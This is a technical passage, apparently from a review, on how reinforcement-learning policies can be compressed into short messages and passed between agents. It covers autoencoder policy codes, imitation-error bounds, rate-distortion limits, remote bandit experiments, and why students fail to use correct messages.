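In Mountain Car, the researchers also rewarded the car for staying high on the slopes. Few of the random policies were good at this, and the autoencoder largely failed to preserve the behaviour. With a network of about 1,200 parameters, 50,000 generated policies and a three-number code, recovery was 1.02 for reaching the flag on the right hill but only 0.47 for height. At the record compression of 121,801 to 1, recovery was again about 1 for the flag, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 for height, depending on the dataset. The team later searched the codes for a policy that stayed high and did not find one.

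A loss that averages over policies makes this outcome likely. If one policy in a thousand does something unusual, reconstructing it badly adds only a thousandth of its error to the average, so the autoencoder can reduce the loss more by slightly improving the other 999. The fourth power in the maze experiment's goal-finding loss countered a similar problem. Tenedini and colleagues' loss squares the difference in each action but has no comparable penalty for losing an entire policy.

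Generating more random policies did not solve the problem either. With the two larger networks and a three-number code, recovery for height was highest with the smallest dataset. For the medium network, it was 0.78 with 10,000 generated policies and 0.53 with 100,000. A larger sample probably contains a better best policy, which raises the standard, but policies like it remain just as rare. However, each figure averages only three repetitions, and the larger datasets did better for the smallest network.

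Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly, and regularly enough that the error is useful. In *Behavior-Guided Actor-Critic*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) trained an autoencoder on an agent's states and actions. They treated a large reconstruction error as a sign that the agent had rarely been in that situation, and gave it a bonus for going there. They note that the autoencoder may still reconstruct an unfamiliar situation well if it closely resembles a familiar one. A sender could use the same error as a warning that a policy is unlike those the autoencoder has learned to compress, but it could likewise miss an unfamiliar policy that closely resembles a familiar one.

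### Small errors over a long episode

A low action error can be misleading because each action affects which states come next. A student that drifts slightly off the teacher's path may reach states where its policy is worse, make larger errors there, and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the student acts differently from the teacher, averaged over the states that the teacher visits, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

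cost(student) ≤ cost(teacher) + T² · ε

For an episode of 100 steps and one wrong action in a thousand, the extra loss can be up to 10, because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the steps after it. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra loss would be 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the squared term as the learner's inability to get back on track.

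In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most u · T · ε if a single wrong action never adds more than u to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards. But ε must now be the error rate in the states that the *student* visits. In the corridor, one wrong step from A adds only two steps if the teacher then takes over. The damaged student still never arrives, because it returns to A every other step and makes the same mistake each time.

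The standard remedy is *data aggregation*, or DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses in a modified form. The student acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the student reached, and the student trains again with these examples added. For a compressed policy, this would mean running the decoded version and comparing it with the original in the states the decoded version reached.

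Tenedini and colleagues instead compared actions in a fixed set of states, spread evenly over the possible range of each state variable. This has the advantage of covering more than the original policy's own path. But a state in Hopper consists of 11 numbers, and most random combinations of height, joint angles and speeds are probably states that the robot never reaches. An average over all of them is therefore a poor measure of behaviour in the few that occur in the middle of a hop.

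Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, a follow-up by largely the same team, give the theoretical link between actions and visited states. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero if they are identical. For an episode of H steps,

D(state occupancies) ≤ H · max D(actions in state s)

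where the maximum is over all states. If two policies have almost the same action probabilities everywhere, their occupancies must therefore be similar. However, the bound depends on the worst state, while training reduces the average. It also grows with the length of the episode: in Hopper, which runs for up to 1,000 steps, a divergence of 0.01 in the worst state gives a limit of 10, which permits two policies to spend nearly all their time in different places.

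Such bounds describe the worst case rather than the typical one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the way the student is trained makes a large difference. They used the *log loss*, which penalises a student for giving the teacher's action a low probability. If the teacher always picks the same action in a given state, and the student uses one network for all time steps, the bound on the reward the student loses relative to the teacher grows linearly with the episode's length rather than quadratically. If the total reward available is also fixed, the bound does not grow with length. Experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider agreed with this. But the analysis mainly covers students whose networks can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and a narrow bottleneck may make that impossible.

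Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, are harder to imitate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie report in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the student's error can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away by themselves. This applies if the student's policy is smooth and deterministic, like those of Tenedini and colleagues. In one simulation, ordinary imitation eventually did worse than applying no control. Committing to several actions at a time helped, as did a more flexible type of policy.

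The theorem applies to students that see only recordings of the teacher and don't know how the system responds. An autoencoder has an advantage over them because it can compare the two policies in any state. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works well when the recordings are spread out enough. The theorem is therefore a reason to run the decoded policy and check which states it reaches, but it does not prove that compression based on actions must fail.

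### Matching visited states instead

Fraschini and colleagues responded to these problems by using state occupancy instead of actions, both to select policies and in the loss. They generated 50,000 random policies and kept the 5% with the highest scores. A policy scores highly if it spreads its time over many states and these differ from the states the policies visit on average.

The new loss is the divergence between two mixtures. One is the average occupancy of a group of original policies, and the other is the average occupancy of their reconstructions. Calculating it directly would require running the decoded policies after every training step. The researchers instead recorded 20 episodes of each original policy and gave each recording a weight:

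weight = Σ P(recorded actions | decoded policy) / Σ P(recorded actions | original policy)

Each sum runs over the policies in the group, and P is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in the recording. The environment's probabilities are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. A recording gets a high weight if the decoded policies would be likely to repeat it. These weights give an estimate of how the group's occupancy would change.

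Fraschini and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, because they recorded the policies without randomness but calculated the weights as if the actions were random. They also rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the decoded policies made every recording half as likely and otherwise behaved in ways that none of the original policies did, the rescaled weights would not change, so the loss could miss the new behaviour.

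Selection by occupancy kept more of the rare policies with high rewards, many of which the older selection by actions had discarded. So the earlier method lost some rare behaviour before the autoencoder received any data.

The team trained four autoencoders for Hopper, one for each combination of selection and loss, to separate the effects of the two changes. They plotted the rewards of the decoded policies over a two-number code. When selection and loss both used actions, most of the map showed low rewards. Changing only the loss made the map smoother but left few good regions, because the dataset contained few good policies. Changing only the selection added good policies to the dataset, but they were scattered across the map. With both changes, the good policies formed connected regions. The comparison relies on visual inspection of a few trained autoencoders, so it supports the explanation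 but doesn't measure the size of each effect.

The search for new skills was a more practical test. In Mountain Car and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm, searching the new codes worked about as well as searching the old ones or using standard reinforcement learning. In Hopper, the search succeeded only with the new codes. For hopping backward, it found a policy that got a higher reward than the best one in the dataset.

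This seems to contradict the earlier paper, where codes trained on actions achieved recoveries above 1 on every Hopper task. The two experiments differ in the number of policies and some code sizes, but also in their measures. Performance recovery is high if just one of 10,000 random codes is good. A search that moves step by step towards higher rewards also needs nearby codes to be fairly good, so that the rewards can guide each step. A high recovery is therefore weak evidence that a code is well organised, and no evidence of accurate copying.

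### When the population matches but its members do not

Fraschini and colleagues deliberately dropped the comparison between each policy and its own reconstruction. They argue that reproducing every policy individually is too restrictive and makes it harder to obtain a smooth arrangement of codes. They want a compact space to search for new skills, so it does not matter for their purpose which code belongs to which original policy.

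A loss that compares only the population's average occupancy can be zero even when the autoencoder fails to preserve the policy a teacher wants to send. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the population consists of one policy that always goes left and one that always goes right. If the autoencoder swaps them, the average occupancy is unchanged and the loss is zero, but both students walk to the wrong end. The loss is also zero if the autoencoder turns both policies into one that picks a side at random and then keeps going, in which case each student reaches the correct end half the time.

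The training is stricter than this example suggests because it uses random groups of five policies. It misses a swap only if both policies are in the same group, which is rare among 2,500 policies. If every possible group of five matched exactly, each policy would have to match too. When two groups that differ in only one member both match, the two policies that differ must have the same error. This holds for any pair, so all the errors are equal, and five equal errors can cancel only if they are all zero.

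Fraschini and colleagues chose the small groups because they found that these kept the autoencoder from collapsing to a single average policy and losing the distinct behaviours with high rewards.

But real training never reaches a loss of exactly zero, and within a group of five, one policy's error can partly offset another's. Training also lasts only long enough for each policy to have a better than 99% chance of being drawn at least once, so many policies may be grouped with only a few others. The loss still favours accuracy on each individual policy, but less strongly than a loss that compares policies one by one.

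An intermediate option would be to compare the occupancy of each policy with that of its own reconstruction. Tenedini and colleagues originally wanted to do this, but they compared actions instead because estimating occupancies for so many policies takes a lot of computation. For a message from one teacher, the test involves encoding and decoding its policy, running both versions from the same starting states, and comparing where they go and what they earn. Performance recovery and a successful search for new skills can't replace this test, because both are possible even when the message decodes to another agent's policy.

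## How much information a policy needs

When a decoded policy behaves differently from the original, the message may have been too small, or the networks may have used it poorly. Distinguishing between these causes requires measuring the message in bits, because the number of values in a message is a poor guide to how much information it can carry.

### Five numbers are more than enough for a maze

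At the usual precision of 32 bits per number, the five-number maze message holds 160 bits. Identifying one of the 225 training tasks takes 7.8 bits, and identifying one of the 1,313 test tasks takes 10.4 bits. Even if a student could only tell low, medium and high apart in each number, it could still distinguish 3⁵ = 243 messages, more than there are training tasks.

The behaviour takes even fewer bits. If the goal lies outside the bottom row and the left column, the agent can go right first and then up, or up first and then right. These two routes share only the start and the goal, so a single wall cell can't block both. The nine such goals need 18 routes, and the other six need ten more, including the detours around a wall. So 28 routes are enough to solve every training task in the fewest possible steps, and specifying one of them takes less than 5 bits.

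Wieczorek and colleagues trained two codes of five numbers each, so raw capacity does not explain why students did better with one than with the other. It also does not explain why students failed in some mazes.

The more likely causes are limits on what small networks can learn. A program with a lookup table could identify each maze by a number from 1 to 225. Such a code is hard for the student's 804-parameter network to use, because neighbouring numbers may stand for unrelated routes, and the network's output changes gradually with its input unless its weights are very large. The numbering would also be useless for a maze that is not on the list. Training therefore favours a smooth code, in which similar tasks have similar messages, and a smooth code uses only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. The sparsity loss pushes the messages even closer together. Training also takes small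 steps for a limited time, so it may settle on a worse code than the networks could represent.

### Entropy, mutual information and rate

The *entropy* of a random quantity X is the average number of bits needed to name its value with the best possible code:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. If one value is much more common than the others, the entropy is lower, and a code can give that value a short name.

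*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a situation S and an action A, it is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A | S) is the average entropy that remains in the action once the situation is known. A policy that always goes right has a mutual information of zero, because the action is the same everywhere. So does a policy that tosses a coin between left and right in every situation. Its actions have an entropy of 1 bit, but a receiver can toss its own coin and needs no message to do so.

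Exact copying is often too expensive, and *rate-distortion theory* deals with how many bits an inexact copy needs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) gives the example of shrinking an image to fewer bits without spoiling how it looks. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the central quantity, the *rate-distortion function*, as

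R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to average d(X, Z) ≤ D

Here X is the original, Z is the copy, and d is the designer's chosen measure of distortion. The minimum is taken over all ways of producing Z from X, so R(D) is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion at or below D. The inverse of R(D) gives the smallest average distortion possible over a channel with a fixed number of bits.

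### One bit for four actions

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, each with a different right action, and the receiver cannot see which one it is in. A two-bit message is enough to identify the right action. With a one-bit message, the receiver can choose correctly at most half the time, because two possible messages can identify only two of the four actions.

With a single one-bit message, the receiver can act correctly at most 50% of the time. The bit has two values, and the receiver can attach one action to each. Each action is right in only one of the four situations, so the receiver acts correctly in at most two of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it averages over strategies that each reach 50% at best.

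A sender that serves several agents at once can do better. With two agents and two bits, it can name the first agent's right action and have both agents take it. The first agent is then always right and the second is right a quarter of the time, for an average of 62.5%, still at one bit per agent. For a longer block of N agents, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on 2ᴺ lists of N actions. The sender transmits the number of the list that best matches the N right actions.

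Rate-distortion theory gives the limit for ever longer blocks. Let D be the share of wrong actions. Once someone knows which action an agent took, the remaining uncertainty about its situation has two parts. The first is whether the action was right, which is worth H(D) = −D · log₂ D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D) bits. The second arises only if the action was wrong, and is the choice among the other three situations, worth at most log₂ 3 bits. Since the situation had an entropy of 2 bits to begin with,

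I(S; A) ≥ 2 − H(D) − D · log₂ 3

The two sides are equal if the errors fall evenly on the three wrong actions, so the right-hand side is R(D). With one bit per agent, H(D) + D · log₂ 3 must equal 1. The solution is D ≈ 0.19, where the two terms are about 0.70 and 0.30. Long blocks therefore allow about 81% of actions to be correct.

The 81% figure does not apply to a one-off message. With one agent and one bit, no code can do better than 50%. Long blocks are also impractical, because the codebook for 50 agents would have 2⁵⁰ lists, or about a quadrillion. The maze message is one-off, since it encodes one task for one student, so a rate-distortion curve for the mazes would give a limit that such a message might not reach.

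### The cost of instructing many agents

Pase and colleagues applied this theory to a sender that is still learning, such as the website owner who instructs a remote controller. In each round, the sender uses one message to tell the controller how N agents, each in its own situation, should act, and then observes the rewards.

The sender learns by *Thompson sampling*. For each action in each situation, it keeps a probability distribution over the average reward. To choose an action, it draws one value from each action's distribution and picks the action with the highest value. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets the highest value, so the sender keeps exploring until the evidence is clear.

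Transmitting this policy exactly requires I(S; A) bits per agent. This number is close to zero at first, because a sender without experience chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities in every situation. In simulations for *Remote Contextual Bandits*, it rose gradually as the sender learned which action suits which situation.

In the long run, the amount of information needed depends on the final policy. Let A* be the best action in a randomly drawn situation, and H(A*) its entropy. The situation fully determines the best action, so the policy that always picks it has I(S; A) = H(A*). Pase and colleagues proved that H(A*) is a threshold for successful learning. They count learning as successful if the average *regret* per round falls to zero, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

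If the channel carries fewer than H(A*) bits per agent, the best policy cannot be sent in full. Some fraction of the actions is then wrong in every round, and regret grows in proportion to time. With a capacity above H(A*), learning can succeed even if some earlier policies need more bits than the channel carries. The sender transmits compressed versions of those policies, mixed with occasional random actions, until it has enough evidence to settle on the best actions. After that, its policy is within the channel's capacity.

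The minimum information a policy needs per decision can be far less than the log₂ K bits required to name any one of K actions. If an advertiser has a thousand advertisements but only two are ever the best choice, one bit per visitor is enough in the long run, while naming any one of the thousand takes about ten.

A channel below the threshold can still be useful. In the example with four actions, H(A*) is 2 bits, so a one-bit channel is below the threshold and the agents' error rate never drops below 19%. They still choose the correct action much more often than the 25% of the time they would by guessing.

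The proof that rates above the threshold suffice assumes an unlimited number of agents, for the same reason that the 81% requires long blocks. It also assumes that an action does not affect the next situation. The second assumption is reasonable for separate visitors to a website but false in a maze, where a wrong step changes which cell comes next.

### Experiments with sixteen situations

Pase and colleagues tested the threshold with 50 agents over 400 rounds. There were 16 equally likely situations and 16 actions. In each situation, the best action gave a reward with probability 0.8, and each other action gave one with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.65. The researchers varied how many situations shared a best action, which sets H(A*).

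The study compared an unrestricted sender with two theoretically optimal compression schemes, whose rates are achievable only with an unlimited number of agents, and with a practical scheme based on clustering. With B bits per agent, the practical scheme sorts the situations into 2ᴮ clusters, gives each cluster a single policy, and sends each agent's cluster number. The controller also needs the cluster policies, which the sender transmits separately and updates only when its own policy has changed considerably.

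Clustering requires a measure of distortion, and the team tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The *forward* divergence, D(π‖Q), penalises a cluster policy Q for giving low probability to actions that the sender's policy π uses. The *reverse* divergence, D(Q‖π), penalises Q for using actions that π avoids.

| Situations per best action | H(A*) | Bits per agent | Clustering, reverse | Clustering, forward |
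|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Lowest regret of all senders | Did not converge |
| 2 | 3 | Below 3 for 200 rounds, then 3 | Almost no further regret at 3 bits | Regret kept growing at 3 bits |
| 1 | 4 | Rounded up from the current policy's cost | Ahead at first | Ahead in the long run |

The second experiment shows the threshold most clearly. While the channel carried too few bits (the paper gives the early rate as two bits in one place and one in another), the regret of all the restricted senders grew steadily. It grew most slowly under the two theoretically optimal schemes, as expected from the gap between 50% and 81% in the smaller example. When the rate rose to three bits, reverse clustering immediately became almost perfect. The sender had evidently learned the best actions during the first 200 rounds but could not yet transmit them all.

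Forward clustering fails because of how it combines policies. Suppose a cluster contains two situations, and the first of three actions is best in both. The sender currently gives the actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in one situation, and 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49 in the other. Minimising the forward divergence gives the ordinary average, which is 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The third action now has a probability of 0.25 in the first situation, where the sender gave it only 0.01. Minimising the reverse divergence gives the geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1, which is 0.87, 0.04 and 0.09. This average favours the action that both policies make most likely.

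Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) had already proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small forward divergence does not guarantee success. However small the permitted error, an approximation can stay within it and still pick the worse of two actions with a constant probability at every step. The reverse divergence carries the opposite risk, that the learner settles on a wrong action and never collects the evidence against it. Occasional random actions fix this second problem, as Phan and colleagues showed, but not the first.

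This explains how forward clustering can fail, but does not fully explain why it failed with one bit. Once the sender has learned the best actions, its 16 policies reduce to two, which two clusters can represent exactly under either divergence. So either the problem arose during learning, or the clustering procedure, which starts from random cluster policies, produced a poor grouping. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

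Forward clustering can sometimes be the better choice. In the third experiment, where every situation had its own best action, its extra exploration led to better results after about 600 individual decisions, or 12 rounds. All these results come from only five runs per setting.

### Compression cannot add information

The *data-processing inequality* sets a limit on every encoder. Suppose Y depends on X, and Z is computed from Y without looking at X again. In the maze experiment, X is the task, Y the teacher's Q-table and Z the message. Then

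I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof counts the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Student feedback can only change which information about the maze the message keeps. The inequality also applies to the next step, from message to student, as long as the student learns nothing about the maze from other sources, such as its memory of bumping into a wall.

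The number of bits in a message does not measure how useful it is. A message that reports ten irrelevant coin tosses carries ten bits but helps nobody. Blackwell's theorem, which the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s, compares signals by their usefulness. A signal Z is a *garbling* of Y if someone could produce Z from Y, possibly with added randomness, without knowing X. The theorem states that this is true exactly when an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with Y as with Z in every decision problem.

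One half of the theorem is easy to see. If Z is a garbling of Y, someone who has Y can garble it themselves and then act as they would have acted on Z, so Y is never worse than Z. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if Z is not a garbling of Y, then Z is better for some decision. Many pairs of signals therefore cannot be ranked. For example, a message that gives only the position of the wall is better for some decisions, and one that gives only the position of the goal is better for others.

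The encoder computes the five-number message from the Q-table alone, so the message is a garbling of the table. An ideal student would do at least as well with the full table as with the message. If a student fell short even with the full table of a nearly perfect teacher, the cause would be a limitation of the student, such as being too small or having trained too little to use the table.

### When a narrower message helps

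A shorter message might help a real student network, which has to learn from a limited number of examples how signals relate to situations. Irrelevant detail makes that harder. An ideal decision-maker would not have this problem because it already knows exactly how they relate.

Suppose two binary digits identify the right one of four actions, but the message also contains ten irrelevant digits, making 4,096 messages possible. A student that memorises the right action for each message, and has seen 100 random examples, will recognise only about 2% of new messages. It guesses at the rest, so it chooses the right action about 27% of the time overall. If the encoder removes the ten irrelevant digits, only four messages are possible, and after 100 examples the same student will almost certainly choose the right action every time.

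However, the benefit comes from removing the irrelevant digits. An encoder that keeps only one of the two relevant digits limits the student to 50%, and one that keeps only irrelevant digits leaves it at 25%. The first maze code had a similar flaw, since most of its variation reflected the position of the wall. The student could also do the compression itself. If it received all 12 digits, it could learn to discard the ten irrelevant ones, given enough training. A neural network may well manage this, at least in part.

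Restricting the message helped in Pase and colleagues' first experiment. With one bit per agent, reverse clustering had lower regret than an unrestricted sender using Thompson sampling. The unrestricted sender learned about each of the 16 situations separately, while clustering made similar situations share a policy, which helped because eight of them had the same best action. But the researchers had set the rate to exactly what the best policy requires, which a designer can't do without knowing that policy. In the second experiment, with too few bits, the unrestricted sender did better. The gain in the first experiment was also faster learning in familiar situations, which doesn't show that clustering helps in new ones.

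Theoretical work on learning with limited information finds a similar trade-off. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) and later papers study agents that deliberately aim for a simplified goal because it takes fewer bits to learn. Arumugam and colleagues summarise a result for an agent that tries to learn a simplified model of its environment instead of the exact one. Over K episodes of L steps each,

regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2K · (L + 1) · √D

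where Γ is a finite constant and D limits the average distortion, here the largest squared error in the Q-values. A larger D lowers R(D), the number of bits the agent has to learn, and so reduces the first term. But it increases the second, which is the lasting cost of aiming for the wrong model. If the number of episodes quadruples, the first term doubles while the second quadruples, so simplification looks best for an agent with little time. As this is only an upper limit on regret, it does not prove that the simplified learner actually wins in a short run. The bits in question also come from the agent's own experience and not from a teacher.

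Research on people is sometimes relevant here too, because it treats the mind as a narrow channel from situations to actions. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call I(S; A) the *complexity* of a policy. If this complexity has an upper limit, the policy with the highest average reward has the form

π(a | s) ∝ P(a) · exp(β · Q(s, a))

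where P(a) is how often the policy chooses the action overall, and β is larger for agents with more capacity. An agent with little capacity therefore leans towards actions that are common across situations. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, two of which share a right action. The exact policy takes 0.92 bits, but an agent with no capacity at all can always choose the shared action and be right two thirds of the time.

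Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned online which of three keys to press for each of three images. The participants preferred simpler policies and were biased towards actions that were useful for several images. Under time pressure, their policies became even simpler. This is good evidence that people compress their policies, but not that compression helps them generalise. In the model, capacity is only a constraint, so more of it never lowers the reward the best policy can achieve. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* also describes capacity as setting an upper limit on performance.

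A narrow channel can also make an agent more robust. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) points out that if an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting one at random will rarely change what it does. It also notes that an agent with few bits avoids risky behaviour that takes many bits to carry out. That may be welcome in a robot that needs to be reliable, but if the teacher's skill is such a manoeuvre, say a fast route along a ledge, the student will take the safe way round instead of copying the teacher.

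To test whether a narrow message helps students generalise, an experiment would have to vary the message's width and keep the rest of the training fixed. The main maze results all use messages of five numbers. Tenedini and colleagues did vary the width, but they measured performance recovery, which does not show how well a student handles new tasks. A more direct experiment would train maze students on messages of, say, two, five and 20 numbers and on the full table of 64 Q-values, then compare them in the mazes with two wall cells. If the students given the full table did worse but caught up after training on more mazes, the short message would have helped because training data was limited.

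## Why a correct message can fail to help the student

A message can contain all the information the student needs and still be useless to it. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from a message, but the student is a small network with limited training and may be unable to learn as much. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted message as from the plain text, while anyone else without the key would learn almost nothing.

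They therefore measure information relative to a set V of possible readers:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best reader in V after it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without X. If V contains every conceivable reader, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a message consists of two random binary digits, and the right action is left if they are equal and right if they differ. The message determines the action, so it carries one bit of information about the action. But a reader that can use only one of the digits learns nothing, because either value of that digit leaves both actions equally likely. If the sender compares the digits itself and transmits the result as a single digit, the same reader gets the full bit. Processing a message can therefore increase its usable information, although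 the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) proves that for any degree of compression, there is a task and a type of reader for which the full original allows perfect decisions, but a shorter message with all the relevant information leaves the reader wrong almost half the time. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but the paper's experiments with language models suggest that they matter in practice. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, a small model chose the right next step 89% of the time by itself, 65% with short messages from a much larger model, and 92% with messages from a copy of itself. Some of the larger model's messages may have been wrong, but when the researchers replayed fixed messages, receivers sometimes recovered the correct content and still took the wrong action.

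Whether a student can use a message also depends on the student's situation. If the goal is in the middle of a corridor, a student at the left end should go right and a student at the right end should go left. An encoder that averages each action's value over both students would find no difference between left and right, and might drop the goal's position as irrelevant. *RAVEN* (2026) avoids this by comparing action values separately for a few types of student situation. This separate comparison accounts for 83% of the gain from communication in its experiments.

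### Unfamiliar goals, unfamiliar walls and new students

Wieczorek and colleagues tested whether their maze students could use correct messages about tasks they had not trained on. They trained students on seven patterns of goals. One pattern evidently covered every goal, which left six patterns for testing students on unseen goals. They compared these students with the wall-avoiding random walker and with misinformed students, which received the message for a randomly chosen task.

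In the two checkerboard patterns, students clearly beat both comparisons on unseen goals, both in familiar mazes and in those with two wall cells. In the other four patterns, students did not significantly beat the walker in familiar mazes, and they beat it in new mazes in only one pattern. Yet in three of these four patterns, students did better with the correct message than with a random one. They had learned to read the messages to some extent, but not well enough to outperform the walker, which, unlike the students, knows where the walls are.

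The checkerboard pattern probably works because every unseen goal is next to training goals. Neighbouring goals have similar messages, so the student can interpret an unfamiliar message by interpolating between familiar ones. If a whole region of the maze is missing from training, the student has no familiar messages from the far side to interpolate from. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that communication about a new task succeeds only if the task can be composed from known ones.

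New walls caused less trouble, and students still beat the walker when the goals were familiar. The messages for these mazes were new, but in most cases the student only had to connect them with familiar routes. The 28 routes that are enough for all the training tasks also solve 1,214 of the 1,313 test tasks in the fewest possible steps.

The results on goals missing from training may reflect poor messages from the encoder as well as misreading by the students, because each pattern had its own codes.

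New students trained on frozen codes still learned them, so a student can learn a code it had no part in making. The feedback codes kept their advantage in every scenario, and students that read them also outperformed the wall-avoiding walker.

A receiver may be unable to read the code of a sender it did not train with. In a simulation in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026), an aerial robot saw which of four sectors contained the goal and sent one of four symbols to a ground vehicle. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98% of the time. When the sender and receiver came from separate training runs, success fell to 14%, below the 24% of a scripted vehicle that received no messages. The best translation the researchers could construct between the codes closed less than a quarter of the gap, so the codes seem to differ in more than which symbol stands for which sector.

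Some codes are easier for newcomers than others. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports such differences between languages invented by language-model agents. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) finds that agents trained in larger communities are better at interpreting sketches by unfamiliar agents.

### Actions the student never tries

A student can also receive a clear message and never discover which action to take in response. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) encountered this problem in *Latent Telepathy* with two simulated robots, a navigator and a scout. The navigator has to pass through one of two corridors in a barrier to reach its goal. One corridor, chosen at random, contains a hazard that the navigator cannot see when it has to choose. The scout stands where it can see the hazard.

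The scout sends a latent message of 64 numbers, which its vision network computes from the camera image. Two more numbers give the scout's position relative to the navigator. The researchers had trained the vision network without labels or rewards to predict how the 64 numbers change from one image to the next, and froze it before the navigator started learning. The navigator then had to learn what the numbers meant using only its reward.

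To isolate the effect of the content, the team kept the receiver, the delay and the training budget the same and changed only what the scout sent. All messages except the raw image also had the same length.

| Content of the message | Navigator chose the clear corridor |
|---|---|
| Latent message | 99.7% |
| One exact bit naming the blocked corridor | 98.8% |
| Raw camera image | 81.9% |
| Nothing (zeros) | 49.6% |
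| Scout's position | 48.4% |
| Scout's path | 47.7% |

The scout never moves, so the position and path messages cannot contain anything about the hazard, and the comparison with them is less informative than it looks. The scout computes the latent message from the raw image, so the image contains at least as much information, but it is 186 times as long. Two of the three navigators given the image learned to use it almost perfectly, and the third stayed at chance. With so few runs, the difference between the image and the latent message could be luck, but it is also what we would expect if the shorter message is easier to use.

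The team then froze trained navigators and corrupted the messages. With intact messages, the navigators always chose the clear corridor when they took their preferred option instead of sampling. When the researchers replaced the content with zeros, random noise, or a real message from another simulation, the navigators chose the clear corridor 46% to 51% of the time on average, so their choice depended on the content. In an earlier grid version of the task, the same test showed that two of twelve successful navigators had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if necessary instead of relying on the message.

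The navigators in the table chose a corridor once per episode, and a separately trained controller then drove them through it. Wang and colleagues adopted this design because their first attempts failed. In those, the navigator set its own velocity ten times a second, and under all six training configurations it ended up always using the same corridor. Even the exact one-bit message didn't help. In two runs with that message, the navigator took the clear corridor 44% and 53% of the time, compared with 51% without a message.

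Flipping the bit changed the navigator's sideways commands considerably and reduced the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal from 100% to 41%, but the robot still entered the same corridor every time. A message can therefore strongly affect behaviour without improving the decision it is about.

The cause was that the navigator never tried the other corridor. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that happened to turn out well, and here the exploration consisted of small random changes to each velocity command. To reach the other corridor, the robot would have to drift the same way for about thirty steps, but independent random changes mostly cancel out. Wang and colleagues express the difficulty as

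z = d · √N / σ

where N is the number of steps available, d is the average sideways command needed (1 is full speed) and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes. The average of N independent changes has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the exploration would have to deviate from its mean.

Each corridor was 1.25 metres to the side of the starting point, and a step at full speed covers 5 centimetres. Reaching a corridor in 30 steps therefore requires an average command of 1.25 / (0.05 × 30) = 0.83. With σ at 0.6, an average that high has a z of about 7.6 and a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. In the grid version, one action moves the robot a whole cell, so both routes appear in training from the start.

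To test whether z predicts failure in general, the team built a much simpler task, in which a point has to move to the side indicated by a one-bit message. They ran 48 combinations of d, N and σ with five random seeds each. They did this for three groups of agents, for 720 runs in total. One group explored through small random changes, another chose a side once per episode, and a control group received a meaningless bit. In the first group, the success rate fell from 100% to zero as z increased, with the midpoint near 4.2. Of its 240 runs, 138 succeeded fully, 102 stayed at chance, and none ended in between. Agents that chose a side once always succeeded, even at a z of 18.3. The threshold also moved with the training algorithm and its learning rate, so 4.2 is not a universal value.

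More noise is not an easy solution. With σ raised from 0.55 to 1.00, the robot still never entered the other corridor in 128 episodes. It did so in 16% of episodes with very strong noise that kept pushing in one direction for several seconds, but then it reached the goal only 11% of the time. The single choice per episode works because it makes both corridors equally likely at the start of training. With this setup, however, the controller could already drive through either corridor and the message only had to select one, so the 99.7% measures something narrower than learning to navigate from messages.

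The maze students did not have this problem, because their training calculated the chance of success exactly and could make them more likely to take the right route even if no student had ever taken it.

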